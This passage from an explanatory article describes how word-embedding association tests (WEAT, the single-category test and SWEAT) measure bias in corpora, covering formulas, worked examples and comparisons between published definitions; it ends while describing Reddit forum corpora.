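# Single-category and SWEAT association tests for comparing word-embedding bias across two corpora

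## Word embeddings and the association test with two target sets

Word-embedding association tests are statistical procedures that measure whether a group of words in a collection of texts (a corpus) is more closely linked with one set of ideas than with another, for instance whether writers use names for a social group more like pleasant words than unpleasant ones. A computer first learns a vector, a list of numbers, for every word in the corpus, and the tests then compare the vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the best known test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. WEAT compares two groups of words within one corpus. The single-category test measures which set of ideas a single group is more closely linked with. The Sliced Word Embedding Association Test (SWEAT) measures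 whether the same group's associations differ between two corpora, such as texts by two communities.

### How words get their vectors

In the 1950s linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor*, for example, both occur near *eye* and *examined*. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Embeddings* (2025) shows how a computer can use this pattern by counting the words that appear up to four words on either side of each occurrence of a given word. In a corpus of Wikipedia text, *pie* appears in that window around *cherry* 442 times and *computer* appears twice. Around *digital*, *pie* appears 5 times and *computer* 1,670 times. A word's counts form a vector, and words with similar neighbours have similar vectors.

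Rows of raw counts are unwieldy because each has one entry for every word in the vocabulary (often 10,000 to 50,000), and nearly all the entries are zero. A word embedding replaces them with short rows, or vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. The word2vec method learns these vectors by prediction, starting with a random vector for every word and adjusting the vectors as it works through the corpus. When *jam* occurs near *apricot*, the algorithm moves their vectors a little closer together and moves the vector for *apricot* away from those of a few randomly drawn words, such as *Tolstoy*. GloVe, short for Global Vectors, instead starts from the co-occurrence counts of the whole corpus and fits the vectors to ratios of the resulting probabilities. With either method, the information lies in the vectors' positions relative to one another, and no single number in a finished vector has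 a clear meaning. The full set of vectors learned from one corpus makes up its embedding space.

Two words can have similar vectors without ever appearing next to each other. The vectors for *wrote* and *said* are similar because both words appear near similar words. A group's name may therefore be close to *poison* in an embedding space even if no sentence in the corpus contains both.

These embeddings are static, so each word has the same vector in every sentence. Later language models compute a new vector for a word in each context. A static embedding gives *fly* the insect and *fly* the verb the same vector, but that vector is useful for describing a corpus because it summarises all of the word's uses there. Static embeddings are also still used. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) documented new English GloVe vectors that they had trained on Wikipedia, Gigaword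 and part of the larger Dolma corpus, because the widely used 2014 vectors had begun to fall behind current vocabulary.

### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors, the association tests use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where the length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Without that division, frequent words would look similar to everything, because they have larger counts and so longer vectors.

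Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three words and three context words, *pie*, *data* and *computer*. The counts for *cherry* are (442, 8, 2), for *digital* (5, 1683, 1670) and for *information* (5, 3982, 3325). For *cherry* and *information*, the numerator is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. The vector lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. The same calculation for *digital* and *information* gives 0.996. *Information* occurs about twice as often as *digital* near these context words, but their cosine is close to 1 because it depends only on the proportions of the counts, which are nearly the same.

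A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. Cosines between vectors of counts stay between 0 and 1 because counts are never negative, but learned vectors also contain negative numbers, so their cosines can fall as low as −1. The cosines in bias tests are usually small, and the tests depend on differences of a few hundredths.

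### The WEAT

The WEAT takes four word lists. The target sets, X and Y, contain the words under study, and the attribute sets, A and B, serve as the poles against which the test measures them. In the standard demonstration, X contains 25 flowers (such as *aster*, *tulip* and *daffodil*) and Y contains 25 insects (such as *wasp*, *maggot* and *bedbug*). A contains 25 pleasant words, such as *caress* and *sunrise*, and B contains 25 unpleasant ones, such as *filth* and *agony*. Using lists rather than single words reduces the effect of multiple meanings, since the verb *fly*, for example, distorts only one of the 25 insect words.

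Everything else rests on one quantity, the association score of a single word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If *tulip* had an average cosine of 0.12 with the pleasant words and 0.05 with the unpleasant ones, its association score would be 0.07. A positive score places a word closer to A, a negative one closer to B. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts:

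s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The two target sets must be of equal size, or the longer list would weigh more. Because the sum grows with the number of words, Caliskan and colleagues also report an effect size, which does not:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y together

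They ran the test on ready-made GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, learned from 840 billion words of web text. Flowers against insects gave d = 1.50. The usual convention in psychology, which counts 0.8 as large, transfers badly to this test. The standard deviation in the denominator covers both target sets, so the gap between the sets inflates it. If all flowers had one score and all insects another, that standard deviation would equal half the gap and d would be exactly 2. This is the highest value the WEAT's effect size can take, whereas a d that divides by the spread within groups has no upper limit.

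A small difference in cosines can also produce a large d. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) split the WEAT into its components and found that flowers have an average cosine of 0.10 with the pleasant words and 0.06 with the unpleasant ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.13 for insects. The mean association scores are about 0.04 for flowers and −0.05 for insects. This gap of 0.09 gives an effect size of 1.50 because the standard deviation of the fifty scores is only about 0.06.

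The p-value comes from a permutation test. Under the null hypothesis the two target sets do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B, and in that case it should not matter which words carry the label "flower" and which the label "insect". The test pools the fifty target words, divides them into two sets of 25 in every possible way, and computes the statistic for each division:

p = share of divisions (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

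The test is one-sided because it counts only divisions that favour the first set more strongly than the real division does. Fifty words can be divided into two equal sets in about 126 trillion ways, so software usually draws a random sample of these divisions. For flowers and insects, Caliskan and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁷. They describe the test in prose as a permutation of the attribute words, but their formula reassigns the target words, as does the WEAT described by Wolfe and colleagues.

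A p-value this small indicates that a random relabelling of these fifty nouns would almost never separate them so well. It does not measure how many of the people who wrote the web text share the association. Caliskan and colleagues note that the "subjects" in their experiments are words, and that the embedding gives at best something like an average over everyone who contributed to the corpus, with no way to observe how those people vary.

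### The psychological test behind it

The reference to subjects comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), on which Caliskan and colleagues modelled the WEAT. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, had students sort words on a computer as fast as they could, using two keys. In one block of trials, flowers and pleasant words shared one key, and insects and unpleasant words shared the other. In another block, flowers and insects swapped keys. A person who associates flowers with pleasantness sorts faster in the first arrangement. The 32 students took on average 167 milliseconds longer per response in the second arrangement, and the effect size, computed from logarithms of the response times, was 1.35.

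The WEAT keeps the IAT's four categories, and most published versions also keep its word lists, but it replaces response time with cosine similarity. It reproduced every IAT result that Caliskan and colleagues tried, including the stronger association of European American names than African American names with pleasant words. The similarity between the effect sizes for flowers and insects, 1.50 in the WEAT and 1.35 in the IAT, means little because the first is divided by the variation among words and the second by the variation among students. Caliskan and colleagues rule out a direct numerical comparison.

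The WEAT also adopted the IAT's comparative design. Greenwald and colleagues described their index as a measure of *relative* implicit attitudes. Bryson (2017), one of the WEAT's three authors, is stricter. She writes in a blog post on the work that it is not quite right to summarise the flower result as "people find flowers more pleasant than insects", because the IAT compares one pair of groupings with the opposite pair and no single part can be separated out. A student who loves flowers and is indifferent to insects could produce the same result as one who is indifferent to flowers and loathes insects.

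Karpinski and Steinman (2006), in *The single category implicit association test*, modified the IAT to measure evaluative associations with a single object, and tried it on soda brands, self-esteem and racial attitudes. Poteau (2006), in *Single category and comparative measures of implicit social cognition*, gave participants an IAT that compared George W. Bush with John Kerry and a single-category test for each man. The IAT correlated only modestly (r = 0.284) with the difference between the two single-category scores. With explicit attitudes held constant, the IAT predicted how participants would vote and the single-category tests did not. The reverse was true for satisfaction with Bush's performance as president, though only barely (p = 0.05). This pattern makes sense because voting means choosing between candidates, while a job rating concerns only one person. It suggests that the choice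 of test should depend on whether the question is itself a comparison.

### Two limits of the WEAT

Adding 0.05 to the association score of every target word leaves the WEAT's statistic, effect size and p-value unchanged, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two target sets have in common. The test therefore cannot show which attribute set either target set is closer to. Wolfe and colleagues found that this matters in the original results. The average cosines below come from their analysis of three of the tests on the same web-text vectors, and the fourth column is the difference between the second and third.

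| Target set | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Difference | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.53 (against weapons) |
| Weapons | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.04 | |
| Flowers | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.50 (against insects) |
| Insects | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.05 | |
| Young people's names | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.21 (against old people's names) |
| Old people's names | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | |

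All three effect sizes are large and positive. Instruments lean toward the pleasant words and weapons toward the unpleasant ones, as most readers would expect. Old people's names, however, also lean toward the pleasant words, just less than young people's names do. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from d = 1.21 that these vectors associate old people more with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. Wolfe and colleagues tested each target set separately and found that only two of the ten original WEATs, those on flowers and instruments, had target sets that leaned significantly in opposite directions. None of the tests on social groups did. The single-category test avoids this problem by measuring one target set directly against the two poles.

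The WEAT is also limited to one corpus at a time. Greenwald and colleagues had used the IAT to compare populations. Korean American students found Korean surnames easier to pair with pleasant words, Japanese American students found the same of Japanese surnames, and the difference between the groups was large (d = 1.88). Bryson explains that she and her co-authors could not look for a similar result with the WEAT because they could not tell which parts of the web either group had written. The 2017 article proposes that large corpora written by members of different groups would make such comparisons possible.

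Even with suitable corpora, running the same WEAT on each gives two effect sizes that are hard to compare. Caliskan and colleagues did something similar as a robustness check, repeating their tests on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. The effect size for flowers against insects barely changed, from 1.50 to 1.54, but it fell from 1.41 to 0.58 for European American against African American names and from 1.21 to −0.08 for young against old people's names. They point to the rarity of many of the names in the smaller corpus as a possible explanation, and the embedding method had also changed. Even with the same method, a drop like the last one would be hard to interpret, because the young names may have lost pleasant associations or the old names may have gained them. The two effect sizes are also on different scales, since each is scaled by the spread of scores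 in its own embedding space, and neither p-value tests the difference between them. SWEAT replaces the second target set with a second corpus and compares the scores of the same words in the two embedding spaces.

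## The single-category test: which pole one target set leans toward

The single-category test (SC-WEAT) keeps the WEAT's two attribute sets but drops the second target set. The WEAT gets both its standard deviation and its random relabellings from the two target sets pooled, so the SC-WEAT needs a substitute for each. Researchers have chosen different substitutes, so two scores called SC-WEAT can differ several-fold on the same vectors.

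### The formula for one word

Caliskan and colleagues published the earliest version alongside the WEAT. It applies to a single word w:

d(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B together

The numerator is the association score s(w, A, B), and the denominator is the spread of the word's cosines across all the attribute words, both pleasant and unpleasant. If the word's mean cosines with the two poles differ by 0.04, d is large when its cosines are similar within each pole and small when they vary widely.

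This is the WEAT's effect size with the roles of target and attribute words exchanged. Here d compares two groups of attribute words by each word's cosine with w, instead of two groups of target words by each word's association score. Its upper limit is therefore also 2 when the poles are of equal size.

Caliskan and colleagues, who called this method the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, scored the names of 50 occupations by their association with female versus male terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. For first names that both men and women bear, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. The score can therefore rank words in close agreement with outside data. Caliskan and colleagues did not use it to decide whether any particular word leans toward a pole. A researcher would need a p-value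 for that word to make such a claim, and their regression gives none for individual occupations.

### The formula for a target set

To represent a concept more robustly than one word can, Wolfe and colleagues extended the formula to a whole target set in their Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT). Its Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT, Level 2 is the single-category test, and Level 3 reports the mean cosines themselves. Level 2 begins by averaging over the target words. For a target set T and an attribute word x:

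u(T, x) = mean of cos(t, x) over all t in T

The effect size then has the same form as before, with u(T, x) in place of the single cosine:

d(T, A, B) = [mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B] / standard deviation of u(T, x) over all words x in A and B together

If T contains only one word w, the mean cosine u(T, x) equals cos(w, x), so the second formula reduces to the first.

The numerator also equals the average of the target words' association scores, because averaging over target words first or attribute words first gives the same result. The order does affect the denominator, as an invented example shows. The target set has two words, each pole has four, and the entries are cosines.

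| | joy | love | peace | happy | hatred | nasty | evil | kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target word | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Second target word | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean, u(T, x) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The Level 2 formula uses only the bottom row. Its mean is 0.11 over the pleasant words and 0.07 over the unpleasant ones, a difference of 0.04. The mean of all eight numbers is 0.09, and the squared deviations from it sum to 0.0078. Dividing by 7 (one less than the number of words, as is usual for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0334, so d = 0.04 / 0.0334 = 1.20. Dividing by 8 instead would give d = 1.28. Published formulas rarely specify the divisor, but with 50 attribute words the choice changes d by about 1%.

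Individually, the two target words have effect sizes of 0.89 and 1.03. The set's effect size is higher, at 1.20, because averaging the words' cosines partly cancels their irregularities. The first word has an unusually high cosine with *joy* and a low one with *nasty*, but the second does not, and the averaged cosines vary less than the first word's. A set can therefore lean clearly toward one pole even when its individual words lean less consistently. For the same reason, averaging the words' d values does not give the set's d.

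### Shuffling the attribute words

For the p-value, Wolfe and colleagues reassign the attribute words. The null hypothesis is that the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" make no difference to how close these words are to the target set. The test then proceeds as in the WEAT, except that it pools and redivides A and B instead of the target sets:

p = share of divisions (Aᵢ, Bᵢ) for which [sum of u(T, a) over Aᵢ − sum of u(T, b) over Bᵢ] is greater than for the real A and B

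The standard deviation drops out of this calculation because it covers the whole pool, which stays the same under every division.

Eight attribute words can form two sets of four in 70 ways. In the example, the real pleasant words have mean cosines that add up to 0.44. Three other sets of four do as well or better:

- *joy*, *love*, *peace* and *hatred* (0.47)
- *joy*, *love*, *happy* and *hatred* (0.45)
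- *joy*, *love*, *hatred* and *nasty* (0.44)

All three contain *hatred*, the only unpleasant word with a high cosine. Together with the real division, they make 4 of the 70 divisions, so p = 4/70 = 0.057.

The formula as printed counts only divisions with a strictly greater gap. In the example, that leaves 2 out of 70, or p = 0.029, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 25 words in each pole, exact ties are rare and the two ways of counting agree. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test matters at any size. A two-sided test also counts the divisions that lean at least as far toward the unpleasant pole, which doubles the share here to 8 out of 70, or 0.114. A one-sided test needs a direction. If the target set leans toward B, the formula above gives a p-value near 1, so the researcher has to swap A and B before using it.

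Whether a given d is significant depends heavily on the length of the attribute lists. Over all possible divisions of the attribute words into two equal poles, d averages zero. If d is computed with the sample standard deviation, its own standard deviation over those divisions is √(2/n), where n is the number of words in each pole. That is 0.50 for eight words and 0.28 for 25. Under the usual normal approximation, d must therefore reach about 0.82 with eight words per pole, but only about 0.47 with 25, to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Adding target words does not lower these thresholds, because the test shuffles only the attribute words. Wolfe and colleagues recommend at least eight words in every list so that it represents its concept adequately.

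### Results on the original word lists

In Level 2, Wolfe and colleagues tested each target set of the ten original WEATs separately. Their WEAT values differ from the published ones by at most 0.01. Six of the ten WEATs have pleasant and unpleasant poles. In the table below, the cosine gap is the difference between the rounded mean cosines with the two poles, and an asterisk marks a significant lean.

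| Target set | Words per pole | WEAT d for the pair | Cosine gap | Single-category d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 25 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 0.60* |
| Insects | 25 | | −0.05 | −0.69* |
| Instruments | 25 | 1.53 | 0.06 | 1.15* |
| Weapons | 25 | | −0.04 | −0.59* |
| European American names (32) | 25 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| African American names (32) | 25 | | −0.01 | −0.31 |
| European American names (16) | 25 | 1.49 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
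| African American names (16) | 25 | | −0.01 | −0.39 |
| European American names (16) | 8 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.12* |
| African American names (16) | 8 | | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Young people's names | 8 | 1.21 | 0.09 | 1.09* |
| Old people's names | 8 | | 0.05 | 0.94* |

The values in the WEAT column range only from 1.21 to 1.53, but those in the last column vary widely. Instruments and weapons again lean opposite ways (1.15 and −0.59), while young and old people's names both lean pleasant (1.09 and 0.94). In the first two tests on European American and African American names, neither set leans significantly toward either pole.

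Those two tests still have WEAT effect sizes of 1.40 and 1.49. The African American names are close to neither list, with mean cosines between −0.01 and 0.01 for both. Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to such names being under-represented in the web text and rarely occurring near the attribute words. The European American names are 0.03 closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The mean association scores of the two groups therefore differ by only about 0.04, and the WEAT divides this difference by a standard deviation of about 0.03. The large effect sizes show that the two lists of names differ consistently, but not that these vectors place African American names more than 0.01 nearer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones.

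The two tests with 16 names per group use the same names and differ only in their attribute words. The African American names have a d of −0.39 with the 25-word lists and 0.63 with the eight-word lists. Neither value is significant, but the sign depends on the choice of attribute words. All four sets of names in the table that are tested against the eight-word lists have positive scores, so part of the pleasant lean of old people's names may come from something these lists share with first names in general. The WEAT removes such a shared lean by subtraction, whereas the single-category test leaves it in the score.

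The weapons' d of −0.59 is significant and the African American names' 0.63 is not, because the weapons were compared with 25 words per pole and the names with eight, which raises the threshold as described above. The asterisks are also consistent with a one-sided test in the direction each target set leans. A two-sided test with eight words per pole would require a d of roughly 0.98, which the young people's names reach but the old people's names, at 0.94, probably do not.

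The largest WEAT effect size of all the tests, 1.81 for male against female names with career and family words, comes mainly from the female names. Their mean cosine is 0.23 with the family words and 0.09 with the career words, for a d of −1.39. Male names are almost equally close to both (0.18 with career, 0.16 with family), and their d of 0.31 is not significant. For mathematics against the arts, the WEAT effect size is a significant 1.05, although each set's mean cosines with male and female terms differ by only 0.01 (0.10 and 0.09 for mathematics, 0.23 and 0.24 for the arts). Neither set on its own leans significantly toward male or female terms.

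### Reading the raw cosines

The mean cosines have no natural zero point. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, sampled 2,000 vectors from a GloVe model smaller than the one used in the original WEATs and found an average cosine of 0.192 between them. The vectors in such a space share a general direction (the space is anisotropic), so even unrelated words look somewhat alike. This background similarity varies between embedding spaces, so the 0.192 may not apply to the larger model. Still, a mean cosine of 0.20 between young people's names and pleasant words is hard to interpret by itself. Its difference from the 0.11 with unpleasant words is more informative, because any background similarity that affects both poles equally cancels out.

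The background may affect the two poles unequally. Ono and colleagues removed it by whitening, which subtracts the average vector from every word and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. They ran the ten original WEATs on seven models before and after whitening. It changed whether the result was significant in more than 30% of the 70 cases, and it raised some effect sizes and lowered others. Their experiments used two target sets, but the single-category test relies on the same cosines and has no second target set to offset a distortion that favours one pole. A gap of 0.01 against a background of this size is therefore weak evidence that a target set leans toward either pole, and a later comparison between corpora is subject to the same uncertainty.

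### Which list is the target

Swapping the target set and the poles changes what the test measures, and the two results can look contradictory. In *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics*, Betti, Abrate and Kaltenbrunner (2022) trained separate word2vec vectors on lyrics by male and by female solo artists. In the male artists' lyrics, career words lean strongly toward male rather than female names, with a significant score of 2.76. When male names are the target set and career and family words are the poles, the score is −0.24, a slight, non-significant lean toward family.

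Both results can hold because they come from comparing different pairs of cosine similarities. The first compares how similar career words are to male names and to female names. The second compares how similar male names are to career words and to family words. Lyrics can mention men's work more than women's and still mention men about as often with family as with work. The statement "male artists associate men with careers" doesn't distinguish between these results, and only the first supports it.

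Psychologists often call groups of people "categories" and qualities "attributes" whichever list supplies the poles, which adds to the confusion. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, call *home* a single attribute and test it against female and male words. In the formulas above, *home*, *house*, *baby* and *family* form the target set, and the words for women and men are the poles.

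### Competing definitions of SC-WEAT

Charlesworth and colleagues compute the same numerator as the ML-EAT but a different denominator. They divide the mean of the target words' association scores by the standard deviation of those scores. Chen, Satish and colleagues (2024) use the same definition in *Beats of Bias*, an analysis of 537,553 English songs. They credit it to Caliskan and colleagues, but Caliskan's single-word formula divides by the standard deviation over the attribute words. The standard deviation over target words would be undefined or zero for a single word.

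The invented example shows how far apart the two definitions can be. Its two target words have association scores of 0.045 and 0.035. Their mean is 0.04 and their standard deviation is 0.0071, so the effect size over target words is 5.7, against the ML-EAT's 1.20. If the scores had been 0.09 and −0.01, with the same row of averaged cosines, the ML-EAT's value would have stayed at 1.20 and the effect size over target words would have fallen to 0.57. The ML-EAT's denominator reflects how widely the target set's similarity varies among the attribute words. The effect size over target words depends on how much the target words' scores differ from one another, and it has no upper limit. Neither definition is wrong, but a large ML-EAT value means that the poles separate cleanly, while a large effect size over target words means that the target words lean consistently toward one pole.

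Betti and colleagues report single-category scores as extreme as 2.78 and −2.79. The ML-EAT formula cannot produce scores this extreme when the poles are equal in size, as theirs are. For the ordinary WEAT, they note that some published implementations use the standard deviation over all the target words and others use a pooled standard deviation. They chose the pooled version, which averages the variances within the two groups and so leaves out the gap between them. Pooling over the two poles of the invented example would raise d from 1.20 to 1.44.

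Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, defines a "single-attribute WEAT" as the average of the target words' association scores, with no denominator. Its one-sided significance test shuffles the attribute words. She applied it to adjectives that writers stereotypically use to describe women, such as *lovely* and *hysterical*, in GloVe vectors from Wikipedia. The adjectives leaned toward explicitly female words, such as *she* and *her*, over explicitly male ones, with a score of 0.069 (p = 0.001). They also leaned toward stereotypically female occupations, such as *nurse* and *nanny*, over stereotypically male ones, with a score of 0.064 (p = 0.0001). She then repeated both tests on vectors from which a standard debiasing method had removed the direction that separates female from male words. The first score dropped to zero, as the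 method guarantees, but the second remained at 0.047 (p = 0.0001). A finding that a target set no longer leans therefore applies only to the poles tested.

The significance tests also differ. Charlesworth and colleagues use a two-sided test: they shuffle the pole words 1,000 times and count the shuffles whose effect size is larger in absolute value than the real one. They recompute the whole effect size each time, and its denominator depends on which words are in which pole, so a shuffle with a small gap can still count as extreme if the gap varies little across the target words. The ML-EAT's test compares only the gap. Betti and colleagues use a one-sided test with random divisions. They also train each embedding five times from different random starting points and accept a result only if it is significant in all five.

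The R package PsychWordVec runs the single-category test when a user enters only one target set, according to its manual page, *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*. The default p-value is two-sided and comes from 10,000 random resamplings. The package's developer recommends the two-sided p-value as more conservative and warns against using the pooled standard deviation for the WEAT, because it may overestimate the effect when there are few target words and their scores are similar. The manual page does not state the denominator for the single-category effect size.

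| Source | Target | Denominator of the effect size | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | One word | Spread of its cosines over attribute words | Regression against outside data |
| Wolfe and colleagues | Set | Spread of its mean cosines over attribute words | Attribute words shuffled, one-sided |
| Charlesworth and colleagues | Set | Spread of scores over target words | Attribute words shuffled, two-sided |
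| Chen and colleagues | Set | Spread of scores over target words | None |
| Dawkins | Set | None | Attribute words shuffled, one-sided |
| PsychWordVec | Set | Not given | Resampling, two-sided by default |

Scores from different rows of this table are not comparable. All the versions share a numerator, the mean cosine with A minus the mean cosine with B. Readers can make at least a rough comparison between papers that report this numerator alongside d, provided the papers use the same vectors and attribute words.

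## The SWEAT statistic: how much the same words differ between two corpora

Results from running the single-category test separately in two corpora are hard to compare, as they are with the WEAT. Bianchi, Marelli and colleagues (2021), in *SWEAT*, proposed a statistic that measures the difference between the corpora directly. It uses one target set W, one pair of attribute sets A and B, and an embedding space for each corpus, E₁ and E₂. They designed it for comparing newspapers with different politics or online communities with different views. Their main interest was polarization, where the target set leans toward pleasant words in one corpus and toward unpleasant words in the other.

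### The formula

SWEAT computes the WEAT's association score separately in each embedding space, written s(w, E, A, B) for space E. The statistic adds up the target words' scores in each space and subtracts:

S(W, E₁, E₂, A, B) = sum of s(w, E₁, A, B) over W − sum of s(w, E₂, A, B) over W

The second sum in SWEAT runs over the same words as the first but uses their vectors from the other corpus, whereas the second sum in the WEAT runs over a second target set. Every cosine is still between two vectors from the same space.

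A positive result means that the target words are closer to A, relative to B, in corpus 1 than in corpus 2, but they may still be closer to B than to A in both. Dividing S by the number of target words gives the average gap per word, which is also the difference between the numerators of the two single-category tests.

SWEAT cancels associations that the two corpora share, whereas the WEAT cancels those that its two target sets share. For example, English speakers in general may write about babies in pleasant terms, and that association drops out if it is equally strong in both corpora. But if a tendency affects all words in only one corpus, SWEAT counts it as part of the target set's difference.

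The subtraction also assumes that a score of 0.05 means the same in both spaces. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that the largest score a word can have depends on the poles. When every attribute vector is scaled to length 1 and the vectors within each pole are averaged, a word's association score equals the distance between the two averages multiplied by the cosine between the word and the direction from B to A. Suppose the distance is 0.6 in one corpus and 0.4 in the other, and a word's cosine with that direction is 0.1 in both. Its scores are then 0.06 and 0.04. Twelve such words would produce a SWEAT of 0.24 even though their cosines are the same in both corpora.

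### A worked example and the effect size

Suppose that a target set of four words has these association scores in two corpora:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Corpus 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

SWEAT is 0.16 − 0 = 0.16. Like the WEAT's statistic, this sum grows with the number of target words, so an effect size has to accompany it. Bianchi and colleagues leave out the formula and explain that it has the same structure as the WEAT's. Written out, it is:

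d = [mean of s(w, E₁, A, B) over W − mean of s(w, E₂, A, B) over W] / standard deviation of all 2|W| scores

Here |W| is the number of target words, and each word contributes two scores, one from each corpus. The article's version of the WEAT takes the standard deviation over X ∩ Y, the words that the two target sets share. This must be a misprint for X ∪ Y, the words in either set.

The eight scores in the example have a mean of 0.02, and their squared deviations from that mean sum to 0.0056. Dividing that sum by 7 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0283, so d = 0.04 / 0.0283 = 1.41. Dividing by 8 instead gives the population standard deviation, 0.0265, and d = 1.51.

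The target set leans toward the pleasant words in corpus 1 and toward neither pole in corpus 2, so the corpora do not lean in opposite directions, even though SWEAT and d both look large. Subtracting 0.02 from all eight scores would change the sums to 0.08 and −0.08, a clear case of polarization, but would leave SWEAT and d unchanged. Bianchi and colleagues therefore use the term polarization only when the two sums have different signs, and their software plots the sums side by side.

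The effect size also does not depend on which scores in the two corpora belong to the same word. All four words in the example score higher in corpus 1, by 0.03 to 0.05. Reversing the order of the scores in corpus 2 would change the differences to 0.08, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.00, which vary much more from word to word, but d would still be 1.41.

### Why d cannot exceed 2

SWEAT's d has the same upper limit as the WEAT's, and a short derivation shows why. Let D be the difference between the two corpora's mean scores. The mean of all the scores lies halfway between them, at a distance of D/2 from each. Let v be the variance of the scores around their own corpus's mean, averaged over the two corpora. The population variance of all the scores together is then

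σ² = v + D²/4

Since v cannot be negative, σ is at least half the size of D, so d = D/σ must lie between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 or −2 only if v is zero, which requires all the target words to share one score in corpus 1 and another in corpus 2. Schröder and colleagues prove the same limits for the WEAT. Using the sample standard deviation lowers the limit slightly, to 1.96 for two sets of 12 scores.

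Cohen's d, the effect size that psychologists normally use, divides D by the spread within the groups, √v. The equation above converts one into the other. Dividing it by σ² and rearranging gives v/σ² = 1 − d²/4, and therefore

Cohen's d = d / √(1 − d²/4)

In the example, σ² is 0.0007, of which 0.0003 comes from variation within the corpora and 0.0004 from the gap between them. The population version of d, 1.51, becomes 2.31. (Cohen's d usually has a sample variance in its denominator, which would make it exactly 2.0 here. With 12 words the choice of divisor matters much less.)

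The correction is small for small effects and grows quickly above 1. An effect size of 0.5 becomes 0.52 and 0.8 becomes 0.87, but 1.31 becomes about 1.74 and 1.8 becomes 4.13. Equal increases in SWEAT's d therefore do not mean equal increases in separation. Chan's manual for the R package sweater (unrelated to SWEAT) nevertheless advises users to interpret the WEAT's effect size like Cohen's d.

Cohen's "small" and "large" labels still do not fit the converted number, because its denominator measures variation among words a researcher picked, not among people. Dropping Word 4 from the example lowers SWEAT from 0.16 to 0.13 but raises d from 1.41 to 1.64, because the remaining scores vary less within each corpus.

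Schröder and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They scored a larger and a smaller selection of stereotypically male and female job titles in the language model DistilBERT. The smaller selection separated the male and female titles more clearly but had the lower effect size. They concluded that the WEAT's effect size can help confirm that a bias exists but is unsuitable for measuring its strength. SWEAT has the same denominator, so the warning applies to it too.

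### Two pairs of Reddit communities

Bianchi and colleagues tested SWEAT on posts from two pairs of Reddit forums (subreddits) that they expected to disagree. They expected AnarchoCapitalism, a forum for people who want markets without a state, to be positive about capitalism and Frugal, a forum about living cheaply, to be negative about it. They also expected BabyBumps, a forum for pregnant women, to be positive about having children and Childfree, a forum for people who do not want any, to be negative. The body of the article dates the posts to 2014, but the appendix gives 2007 to 2015.

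The target words come from the 100 most frequent content words that occur in all four corpora. These were sorted into topics by hand, and ambiguous words such as *fine*, which can mean "good" or "a financial penalty", were removed. Each topic has 12 words. The capitalism list has seven words about money (*price*, *cost*, *value*, *profit*, *interest*, *wealth* and *capital*) and five about business (*trade*, *market*, *competition*, *companies* and *economic*). The parenting list has six words for children (*child*, *children*, *kid*, *baby*, *son* and *daughter*), four for parents and families (*parent*, *mother*, *father* and *family*), and also *pregnant* and *birth*.

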